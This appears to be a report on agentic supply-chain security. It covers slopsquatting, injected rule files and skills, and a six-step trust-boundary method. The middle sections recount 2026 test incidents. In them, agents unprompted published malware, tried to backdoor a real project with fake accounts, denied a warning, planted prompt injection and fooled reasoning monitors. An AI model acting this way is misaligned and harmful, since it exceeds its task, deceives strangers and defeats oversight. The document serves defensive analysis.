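An attacker must register an invented package name before a victim's model produces it, so a name that appears once by chance is unlikely to reach a victim. Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The invented name appeared in all ten repeats in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. An attacker can run the same test and register only the persistent names. The 43% does not apply to invented names in general, because the team selected these prompts for having produced one. Real developers would also word their requests differently, which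 might make a name recur less often.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Churilov concludes that these models invent packages at about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is approximate because he took package names from install commands and import statements in the code, rather than asking the models to list packages. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was no longer much worse than the commercial ones.

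All five models invented the same 104 names. These are especially useful to an attacker because registering just one could reach users of several companies' models. The attacker cannot register all of them, because four belong to a part of npm reserved for one organisation and PyPI blocks some names.

Few people seem to have exploited this opportunity so far. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and people registered 25 of them over about six months. One of the resulting packages contained malware, but he did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Cost does not explain the low number, since he estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160, and registering a name is free. At least 23 of the packages the models suggested had once contained malware that the registries later removed.

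### Agents that can look a name up

Churilov did not test agents that can search for information, and notes that searching could eliminate invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) provides some support for this, finding that supplying eight models with retrieved information reduced their average rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. But these were tests of models writing code, and an agent that can query a registry before installing anything might do better or worse.

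Checking only that a package exists offers little protection against slopsquatting, because an unregistered name fails to install anyway and a name that an attacker has registered passes the check. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for suspicious package names in code generated by locally run models. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An agent would need further evidence, such as who published the package and how long it has been available.

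The librepods experiment shows that internet access alone does not stop agents from fetching the wrong repository. Developers often give only a project's name, and the agent must work out which GitHub account owns it. Spira and colleagues report that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular repositories. Coding agents that could download repositories from the internet fetched the planted copy in 35% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up. The coding-agent tests used a single project and no package registry, so the rates may not apply to packages.

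### react-codeshift and copied instructions

An invented package name can spread even if no model ever produces it again. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen describes a case he found in which agent skills kept repeating one.

On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public repository. At least two contained instructions for agents to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name seems to combine two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the repository, one user put the skill into more than 30 of their own projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name.

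Eriksen registered the name on 14 January and published a harmless package under it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, a normal number of automated downloads for a new package. Most new packages then get no more downloads, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents following the skills were responsible. This is plausible, but he reports no direct record of an agent downloading the package, and people or other automated tools could have made some of the downloads.

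The 237 repositories all trace back to one mistake, so they are weak evidence of how often models invent names. They do show how a skill can make such a mistake permanent, because an agent receives the invented name every time it loads the copied skill. In the experiments by Spracklen and colleagues, a model had to invent the same name again to recommend it to another user.

Attackers can also write such instructions on purpose. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes a rule file that makes an agent import an attacker's package instead of a real one, such as the Python package numpy. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) reports that, in several tests, skill text written to look harmless led models to invent more packages than an ordinary skill did. In tests with a version designed to be hard to notice, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands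 ran package installations 28% to 43% of the time.

An attacker who controls a project's setup instructions may only need to change where the agent downloads a package from, keeping the package's real name instead of inventing one. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested nine combinations of agents and models on ordinary-looking instructions, and the agents installed packages from untrusted registries "almost unconditionally".

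### Repeated attempts

Low success rates can still be dangerous when attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that all n = 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The expected number of successes is one, but that is an average over series of attempts that produce several successes and series that produce none. The attacker would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

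The formula gives the wrong answer if the attempts all succeed or fail for the same reason. If one issue title in a hundred always works on a particular agent and the other 99 never do, an attacker who picks one title at random and submits it 100 times has only a 1% chance of at least one success. Picking a new title at random for every attempt raises that chance to about 63%. The agent's success rate on a benchmark would be 1%, but readers couldn't tell from that figure alone whether repeating the same attack was worthwhile.

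Invented package names show a similar pattern. In the test by Spracklen and colleagues, the names reappeared in roughly half of the repeats on average. If each repeat had been independent, with a 50% chance of producing the name, it would have appeared in all ten about once in a thousand cases. It actually did so in 43% of cases, because some prompts reliably produced the same name and others did not.

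Attacks on many projects may also succeed or fail together, for example if the projects use the same model and have copied the same workflow. If a 1% success rate reflects a 1% chance that a new attack works on all 100 projects, the expected number of compromised projects is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none is compromised and a 1% chance that all are.

Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. An attacker who sees a refusal can reword the text, although the Nx attackers' revisions show that a new version can cause more refusals. A maintainer who notices a suspicious issue can switch off the workflow, which prevents further attempts through it from succeeding.

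## Agents that attacked supply chains without being asked

In three sets of security tests in 2026, AI agents attacked software supply chains although no user had asked them to and no outsider had planted instructions for them. Two of the attacks took place on the live internet, where one agent published a malicious Python package and another tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. In the third set, a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs.

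To measure how well the models could attack computer systems, the testers told the agents to break into something. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, an agent has to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. The testers had also switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking in the public versions of the models. But nobody had asked the agents to attack people and projects outside the exercise.

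### A malicious package on PyPI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

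One of the four was a supply chain attack. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model for security work, had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. In the exercise, it found instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. As in slopsquatting, anyone could register the package's name, and the agent spent most of the session trying to publish a malicious package under it.

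According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, so the package went to the real PyPI. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to examine them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the vendor's live database.

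The package might have done much more damage under another name. Only a fictional company's instructions mentioned it, which probably explains why it reached scanners but, as far as Anthropic can tell, no developers.

### A pull request to a real project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident on 28 July. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

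The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) rightly warns against treating the counts of 17 actions for Mythos 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol as rates, because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. Counting the runs that included such actions is a little more informative. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been among Mythos 5's 43. Even these runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

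In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into myNetwork, an open-source project with no connection to the test. While searching the internet for material related to the test, the agent had found a repository whose name matched a keyword, and then a developer whose email domain matched an entry in its network records. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the test environment would automatically install this developer's software, and that a compromised release would give it control of that machine.

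The agent submitted a pull request that combined a working bug fix with a hidden program that installs malware. If the maintainer had accepted it, the code would have compromised anyone developing the project and, later, people who downloaded its installers. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* names the student as Sinan Can Demir.

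Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer refused the pull request.

The agent also used prompt injection, hiding instructions in an issue for any coding agents that might read it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

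### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then looked for the same behaviour in a simulation where all the targets were simulated and the cyber classifiers were off, and published the results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates of completed supply chain attacks as 29.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

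The test environment had no internet access. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, Astra proposed an attack on outside software, wrote malicious code, and created fake identities to submit and praise the code. It also made harmless contributions to win the reviewer's trust, and the reviewer eventually approved the malicious code.

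The 29.2% therefore depends on both how often Astra tried to attack and how often it deceived a reviewer. Astra may have tried in more than 29.2% of runs, and a more suspicious reviewer would have lowered the completion rate.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks, so the result may overstate the risk when someone is supervising the agent.

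### Misconfiguration, persistence and scope

An agent may attack real systems because a misconfigured environment exposes them and the agent treats them as part of an exercise. It may also pursue its assigned goal too aggressively or ignore the limits of its task. These explanations can all apply to the same incident, but they call for different remedies.

Misconfiguration best explains the PyPI case, because the package could not have reached real machines without the accidental connection. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend.

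It explains less of what happened at AISI, which had deliberately given the agents internet access. An error in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its intended scope, but AISI points out that an agent also took unsanctioned actions in runs with the correct instructions. None of the accounts attributes Astra's attacks to a misconfiguration.

Setup errors are also hard to eliminate. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the internet off, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration started both models further inside the simulated network than AISI had intended.

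Both live cases provide good evidence of excessive persistence. AISI concludes that the agent acted as it did to complete its task, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The comparison fits an agent that does what it was asked to do, but by means the person asking would never have accepted.

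In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier, milder explanation, which had relied too heavily on Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed each piece of output from the PyPI run to a fresh copy of the model, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

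The researchers also restarted the model from points in the recorded run after changing the text it saw. When they added stronger signs of a real system shortly before the model committed to the malicious package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the environment.

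It is harder to show that the agents disregarded their scope in the live incidents. Anthropic did not specify in its prompts which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents not to use the internet against real people. A human tester would have understood that deceiving strangers was out of bounds, but the agents did not break an explicit rule against it.

Later experiments tested whether agents obey explicit limits. In the PyPI replays, a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, the figure fell to 40%. In AISI's simulation, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after its instructions limited it to the listed local systems. These results are more direct evidence than either live incident that agents disregard the scope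 of their task.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the myNetwork attack. In replays from one point in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that telling the model its target was a real person unrelated to the test did not make it attack less often.

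In Anthropic's PyPI experiment, by contrast, a line stating that the server was live on the public internet always stopped the original upload, though in 22% of those replays the agent then looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The experiments used different incidents and wording, so it is unclear why a plain statement worked in one and not the other. A developer could not safely rely on such a statement in either case.

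### Security tests and ordinary work

These tests differ greatly from normal software development. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets unsurprising, given that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers. Unlike an agent updating a library, an agent told to break into a network already has a reason to look for ways to deceive and compromise others.

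Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says the cyber classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. It also searched about 481 million transcripts from a wide range of tests and training environments and found no other cases as serious as the four it had disclosed. This suggests such incidents are rare in Anthropic's records, but it does not measure how often agents with internet access behave this way, because most of the transcripts came from situations that were not comparable.

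Newer models may also behave better. In a simulated replication of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show how they would have acted on real systems.

Simulation awareness also limits what we can conclude from the Astra results. A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely because nobody can be hurt, or may behave better because it expects someone to examine its actions. AISI's transcripts are not enough to fully separate these possibilities. According to Help Net Security, AISI concluded that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

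The narrower problem of agents breaking the rules of a test appears to be common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found in July that every model it examined sometimes tried to complete cybersecurity tasks through out-of-scope or prohibited actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Most such actions are far less serious than the attack on myNetwork, and they also occurred in security tests. Nobody has measured how often coding agents make comparable attempts during everyday work.

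### The agent as an untrusted insider

An insider threat is someone who misuses access that an organisation legitimately gave them. Analysts should consider agents in the same way, without assuming that they have human motives. The agent at AISI chose a harmful method itself, rather than being tricked by an outsider as a confused deputy is, so filtering outsiders' messages for hidden instructions would not have removed the cause.

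Making a model more resistant to prompt injection does not necessarily stop it from attacking supply chains without being asked. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injected instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it was less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Yet Astra completed supply chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation. Both can be true because resisting injected instructions and choosing acceptable ways to complete a task are different abilities. In its plans for releasing Astra, OpenAI also lists malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to serious harm.

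An agent's account of its own actions is also weak evidence that they are safe. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. The monitor also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. On GitHub, the agent that had written the code also wrote the second account's supposed review of the pull request. Demir reached a reliable conclusion by running the code himself in isolation.

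Written instructions can help, as the scope reminder did, but their effect may fade as the agent works. Credential restrictions do not depend on the agent remembering or accepting them. An agent without permission to publish a package cannot use its own credentials to do so, whether the idea came from a stranger's issue or its own plan. But both agents that attacked real targets obtained new accounts during their runs, so an analysis of only the credentials they started with would have missed the ones they used.

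## How to analyse an agent's trust boundaries

A trust-boundary analysis determines who can influence each of an agent's actions, and whether the project would let those people take the action themselves. The analyst assumes that anyone whose words reach the model may be able to steer it, and so does not try to predict how the model will respond to particular text.

This is pessimistic, since GPT-5.2 ignored nearly all of a standard set of injections, but it fits what happens when attackers adapt. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). Their developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of them. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept adjusting its attacks and got past most of the defences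 more than 90% of the time. The 500 participants in an online competition defeated all twelve.

### The six steps

The method combines ordinary threat modelling with a rule from the 1970s about the integrity of data:

1. List everything the agent reads, loads, holds and writes.
2. Record who can write to each source.
3. Give each source an integrity level.
4. Give each action the level it requires.
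5. Follow the agent's outputs into caches, memory, branches and later jobs.
6. Resolve each violation by removing an input, removing authority, splitting the agent or adding an outside check.

The list of what an agent reads should include tool output and error messages as well as the files its user has in mind. The list of what it loads should include settings, hooks, skills, plugins and MCP tool descriptions. Network access belongs on the list of what it holds, because an agent with an open connection may be able to obtain credentials it did not start with, as agents did in the security tests at Anthropic and AISI.

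An agent's outputs are easy to overlook. A tool that fetches pages can also send data out, as in the attack on Claude Code through Hugging Face. Even a label the agent adds to an issue matters if it triggers another workflow.

The analyst should look up the actual permissions to record who can write to a source, instead of relying on what the designers intended. Anthropic's mistaken trust in every GitHub App shows why. The writers also include anyone who can change a text after it is checked but before the agent reads it, or who can move a version label such as v1 to different code.

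A source's integrity level is the rank of its least trusted writer. A stranger may have written a pinned component but can no longer change what the project receives, so the component's level is that of the person who examined and approved that exact version. If a maintainer pinned it without examining it, the pin doesn't justify giving it the maintainers' level.

An action requires the trust level of the least trusted person whom the project would allow to take it without approval. For example, anyone may comment on a public issue, but only maintainers may publish a release. The agent's credentials do not determine this level because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which specific actions someone has authorised.

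The same action can require different levels in different sessions. If an agent can read a secret, its public comments might disclose it. Only a maintainer may decide to disclose a secret, so commenting requires the maintainers' level in a session where the agent can read one.

Anything the agent writes can become an input to something else, so the analyst gives each output a level and lists it as a source for every job that reads it. The AGENTS.md file in the attack on OpenAI's repository was one such output.

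### The integrity rule

The rule for comparing levels comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 low-water-mark model. Under this model, a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy material it has read. It then cannot change anything with a higher level.

For an agent, let I(x) be the integrity level of a source x. The level of a session s is the lowest level among all the sources it has read or loaded:

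I(s) = min I(x), over every x that s has read.

Let r(a) be the level that an action a requires. The action may proceed unchecked only if

I(s) ≥ r(a).

Suppose maintainers have level 2 and strangers have level 0. A maintainer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent reads a stranger's issue about it. The session's level is min(2, 0) = 0, even if the agent also reads a hundred files that the maintainers wrote. The rule uses the minimum rather than an average because one malicious sentence may be enough to steer the agent.

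r(a) is the rank of the people who could take the action themselves, so the rule prevents an agent from doing for an outsider what the outsider could not do directly. The compiler in Hardy's confused deputy case broke this rule.

A new file written by session s gets the level I(s). If the session adds to an existing store y, such as a cache, the store's level becomes min(I(y), I(s)). The analyst then recalculates the level of every job that reads the store, and repeats both steps until no level changes. The process always ends because levels can only fall, and with three levels each store can fall at most twice.

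A design-stage analysis has to count everything a session could read, so an agent with a web browser starts at level 0. A system that enforces such a rule at runtime can count only what the agent has read.

An action must meet the rule before it can proceed unchecked, but meeting the rule is not sufficient. An agent that has read only maintainers' text may still misunderstand a request and delete the wrong branch. It may also exceed its scope without any prompting, like the agents in the security tests that behaved as untrusted insiders. The rule limits outsiders' influence but does not improve the agent's judgement, so a project may want a person to approve a release even when every source has the highest level.

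### A worked example

This example uses an invented JavaScript library with a set-up like Cline's but simpler. Strangers have level 0, contributors level 1 and maintainers level 2. The project runs three automated jobs.

The triage agent starts whenever someone opens an issue. It can add labels, post comments and run commands on a temporary machine, which the hosting platform erases afterwards. The key for using the model is stored outside that machine, and the agent has no other secrets. A test job runs the tests on contributors' branches and reports whether they pass. A release job builds the main branch and publishes the package, using a publishing token that the triage agent never holds.

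The test and release jobs load dependencies from a shared cache to save time. The maintainers have examined and pinned each dependency. The release job checks a dependency against its pinned hash when downloading it from npm, but not when loading it from the cache. Any job on the main branch can write to the cache, while jobs on contributors' branches can only read it.

The maintainers' first list of sources looks like this:

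| Source | Who can write to it | Level | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Anyone | 0 | Triage agent |
| Contributor's branch | Contributors | 1 | Test job |
| Main branch, including AGENTS.md | Maintainers | 2 | Triage agent, release job |
| Dependency cache | Release job only, the maintainers believe | 2 | Test job, release job |

The session levels follow directly:

I(triage) = min(0, 2) = 0

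I(test) = min(1, 2) = 1

I(release) = min(2, 2) = 2

Labels and comments require level 0. The maintainers also give level 0 to the triage agent's commands, because the machine is temporary and contains no secrets. Reporting a test result requires level 1, since contributors can already influence the result by changing the tests on their own branches. Publishing requires level 2, and every job meets the rule.

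But the maintainers have not yet traced where the triage agent's outputs go. On this platform, a job triggered by an issue runs on the main branch, so the agent's commands can write to the cache. A stranger could therefore open an issue that gets the agent to put an altered dependency in the cache. The cache's trust level falls to min(2, 0) = 0, and so do the trust levels of the two jobs that read from it.

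The violating path starts with the issue, which steers the agent into running a command that changes the cache. The release job then runs the altered dependency where it can reach the publishing token, so the stranger's code could copy the token or add malware to the package. Protecting the token from the triage agent does not block this path.

The maintainers first change the release job so that it ignores the cache, downloads every dependency again and checks the hashes. When they apply the rule again, the release job is back at level 2, but the test job is still at level 0. A stranger could make a contributor's faulty code appear to pass its tests, which might lead a maintainer to merge it.

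They then take away the triage agent's ability to run commands, leaving it with one tool for choosing a label from a fixed list and another for posting comments. They also delete the cache and rebuild it from checked files, because stopping new writes does not clean the old entries. The cache returns to level 2 and the test job to level 1.

| Action | Required level | First pass | Cache followed | Release job ignores cache | Agent's commands removed too |
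|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent labels or comments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triage agent runs commands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No longer possible |
| Test job reports a result | 1 | 1 | 0 (violation) | 0 (violation) | 1 |
| Release job publishes | 2 | 2 | 0 (violation) | 2 | 2 |

Removing the commands and rebuilding the cache would have satisfied the rule without changing the release job. But the publishing token's safety would then depend entirely on the harness enforcing its tool limits, and RyotaK's work on Claude Code showed that such limits can fail. With both changes, an attacker who got past those limits could spoil test results but could not reach the token through the cache.

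With the redesign, releases take longer, and the triage agent can no longer run a program to reproduce a reported bug. If the maintainers need that, they can have a separate agent reproduce bugs in a repository with no shared cache and no credentials. A person would have to read its report before acting on it.

### Choosing where to add a check

The release job's problem began at another boundary, where the triage agent wrote to the cache. Kim and colleagues recommend tracing such inherited problems to their origin. In their reconstruction of the SolarWinds attack, they found three gaps that arose at the boundary where they appeared and one inherited from an earlier boundary. They argue that a provenance attestation for the finished program, checked before SolarWinds signed the update, would have interrupted the attack.

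They also suggest examining a proposed check by asking what remains unproven after something passes it. They studied 75 security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which a check worked correctly but still let something harmful through. The check left open who was really behind the message or file in 64 incidents, where that item could reach in 62, what it would do in 59, and whether an earlier assurance was still valid in 40. Most incidents involved several of these gaps. The researchers assigned the categories themselves from public reports, so the exact counts matter less than the four questions.

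In the invented library, a matching hash proves that the release job received the approved file, but not that the file is harmless. Confidence that it is harmless depends on how carefully the maintainers examined it. Similarly, checking who triggered an agent does not prove that the text stayed the same until the agent read it.

The Terok environment, built by Vyskočil and colleagues, applies several of these remedies together. It treats the agent, any instructions in the text it reads, and the code it writes as untrusted. The agent works in a container, a restricted environment separate from the developer's files. A firewall blocks outgoing connections that the user has not allowed. A credential vault inserts keys into the agent's network traffic from outside the container, so the agent can use a service without having access to the key. The agent commits its code to a local copy of the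 repository, and a person decides what to forward to the real repository.

Terok still assumes that the host machine, its operating system, the software that isolates the container, and the safeguards outside the container can be trusted. It does not address whether the model's vendor is trustworthy. Every analysis needs a written list of such assumptions, because the levels in the tables may not hold if any of them is wrong. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that reviewing the agent's work is a burden, and that it is difficult if the agent tries to hide something.

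### STRIDE for agents

STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types, remains useful for analysing the ordinary software around a model. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to OpenClaw's source code. They drew a data-flow diagram and marked three main boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent passes work to tools and skills, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary, they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which part of the program connected the two.

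The team dropped repudiation, in which someone can deny having taken an action, because it concerns audit logs. It also dropped most denial of service, which is hard to see in source code. It split tampering into two categories, because different parts of the program handle text that enters a prompt and data that steers a tool. The five resulting categories were prompt handling, tool and skill execution, permissions and isolation, network communication, and authentication and authorisation.

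Zhang and colleagues used these categories to write rules for two code scanners, then tested them on 217 disclosed OpenClaw flaws that they had not used to write the rules. One scanner found 66.8% of the flaws, up from 21.7% with existing rules, and the other found 75.1%, up from 13.8%. But a trial on current code produced so many doubtful alerts that people would have to sort through them by hand.

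An analysis of a whole project should probably add repudiation back in, because reliable logs of the agent's actions might have settled who chose the malicious package in the PromptMink case.

In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) instead add a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. Their software reads a system diagram and suggests threats. They trained and tested its diagram-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples, so the test results are weak evidence of how well the software would handle diagrams of real systems. The extra category helps the analyst remember to consider prompt injection, but the analyst still has to work out where a successful injection could lead.

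In the invented library, a diagram of only the triage agent's own software would leave out the release job and might leave out the cache. If the diagram covered the whole project, STRIDE's tampering category would lead a careful analyst to ask who can write to the cache. With the integrity rule, the analyst can also work out what the answer means for every later job.

### Four boundaries around a coding assistant

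*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists four boundaries that a coding agent should maintain. The user's instructions should take priority over outside content. The agent should treat a tool's response as data, not instructions. One tool should not be able to influence another, and past sessions should not affect the security of the current one.

Maloyan and Namiot state that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one of these boundaries adequately. This figure deserves little weight. They drew their results from other studies without repeating the experiments, and their paper compares five platforms, but 73% does not correspond to a whole number of them.

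The list is a useful reminder, especially the boundary between sessions. That boundary exactly describes the flaw in OpenAI's repository, where one run of an agent left instructions for the next. It fits the invented library less well, because the triage agent there affects an ordinary release script that contains no model and has no earlier agent sessions. To cover that case, an analyst would have to extend the idea to everything that any job leaves behind.

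### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a much quicker test. An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. One server that connected agents to GitHub provided all three. It could open private repositories, read issues from strangers, and create pull requests that revealed the repositories' contents. Willison advises users to avoid the combination, because vendors cannot protect people who connect tools from different sources.

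The trifecta is a special case of the integrity rule. Untrusted content lowers the session to level 0. If the session can also read private data, sending a message externally may disclose that data, so it requires level 2. The action breaks the rule because 0 is less than 2. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the violation.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C). An agent should have no more than two of these within one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, it must have human supervision or another reliable way to validate its actions.

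One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can access production systems (B) and change them (C). To keep the agent from processing untrusted input (A), the company filters everything it reads by who wrote it, which is close to assigning integrity levels. Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers harmful changes as well as stolen data.

He soon updated *New prompt injection papers* (2025) to object that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, although that pairing can do harm even without access to private data. One of the framework's developers accepted this, said Meta had revised the diagram, and described the rule as a minimum bar. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to principles such as giving an agent as little authority as possible.

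The invented triage agent shows why the objection matters. Its comments required level 0 because anyone may comment on an issue. But the agent comments from the project's own account, and users might install a package it recommends. If only maintainers should be able to speak for the project, a freely written comment requires level 2 and the agent breaks the integrity rule. The maintainers could let it choose from prepared replies instead. The Rule of Two permits freely written comments here, since the agent has only A and C.

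Neither quick test finds the path through the cache if the maintainers check one agent at a time. The triage agent reads untrusted text and can communicate, but it has no private data or sensitive access. The release job has a secret and can publish, but the maintainers believe all its inputs are trustworthy. The job also isn't an agent, so they might not test it at all. Counting the cache write as a change of state makes no difference, because the triage agent already has property C. Starting the release job in a fresh session doesn't help either, because it still loads the altered file.

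Conversely, checking the whole project as if it were one agent is too broad, because the test can't distinguish the dangerous design from the safer one. The project accepts public issues, holds a publishing token and publishes packages, so it has all three properties both before and after the redesign, even though the redesign removed the path through the cache.

Meta's fuller explanation does offer a way to find the problem, because it advises developers to stop an attack from completing the chain from untrusted input, through sensitive access, to a harmful action. Maintainers who traced that chain across jobs and asked who could have written each cached file would find the stranger, but they would also be doing most of the six-step analysis. The trifecta and the Rule of Two are most useful as quick checks before someone connects a new tool. Passing them is not enough for agents that share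 storage with other jobs.

### When everything becomes untrusted

One objection to integrity levels is that they soon fall too low to be useful. An early model for protecting secrets had the opposite problem. Documents took on the highest secrecy level in use, so an unclassified dictionary became secret if someone checked it while writing a secret report, and over time everything drifted towards the top level.

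Under the low-water-mark rule, integrity levels fall over time. An agent that reads one web page at the start of a long session stays at level 0 until the session ends. The files it writes then lower the level of the next session that reads them. Eventually every important action needs approval, and developers who face constant requests may approve them without reading them. This objection to the rule is largely right for a general-purpose agent that browses the web and publishes software in the same session.

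However, a low level does no harm if the agent's actions don't require a higher one. The redesigned triage agent is always at level 0 and can still categorise issues. An agent in an isolated container can also install packages and run tests at level 0, as long as everything it produces is checked before it leaves. The drawback is that someone has to do that check, usually when the developer wants to use the work.

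Splitting the agent into two sessions can also limit what an outsider can do. One session reads the issue and passes one of a few fixed values, such as "bug" or "question", to another session that has more authority. The outsider may still cause the first session to choose the wrong value, but cannot pass a command to the second. This protection is lost if the first session passes on a written summary, because the summary may repeat the outsider's instructions. Restricting the output to a few values also discards most of the useful information in a bug report.

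An agent's integrity level falls only when it reads something untrusted, so it can finish an important task first. Meta describes a one-way switch in which an agent first uses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate when it accesses internal systems. This protects private data, but under the integrity rule the agent should also lose the ability to change those systems, because it may still be following something it read online. Tasks that need to browse and make changes throughout do not fit this arrangement.

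People can raise the level of an agent's output by reviewing it, as open-source maintainers already do when they check a stranger's code before merging it. But the new level is only as reliable as the review, and NVIDIA's experiment showed how a misleading description can hide a change from a busy reviewer. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study of more than 33,000 pull requests written by agents, which found that proper review, especially for security, takes more human effort. Automatic filters for prompt injection take less effort, but attacks defeated the twelve tested defences, so passing a filter is a poor reason to raise a level.

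### What diagrams leave out

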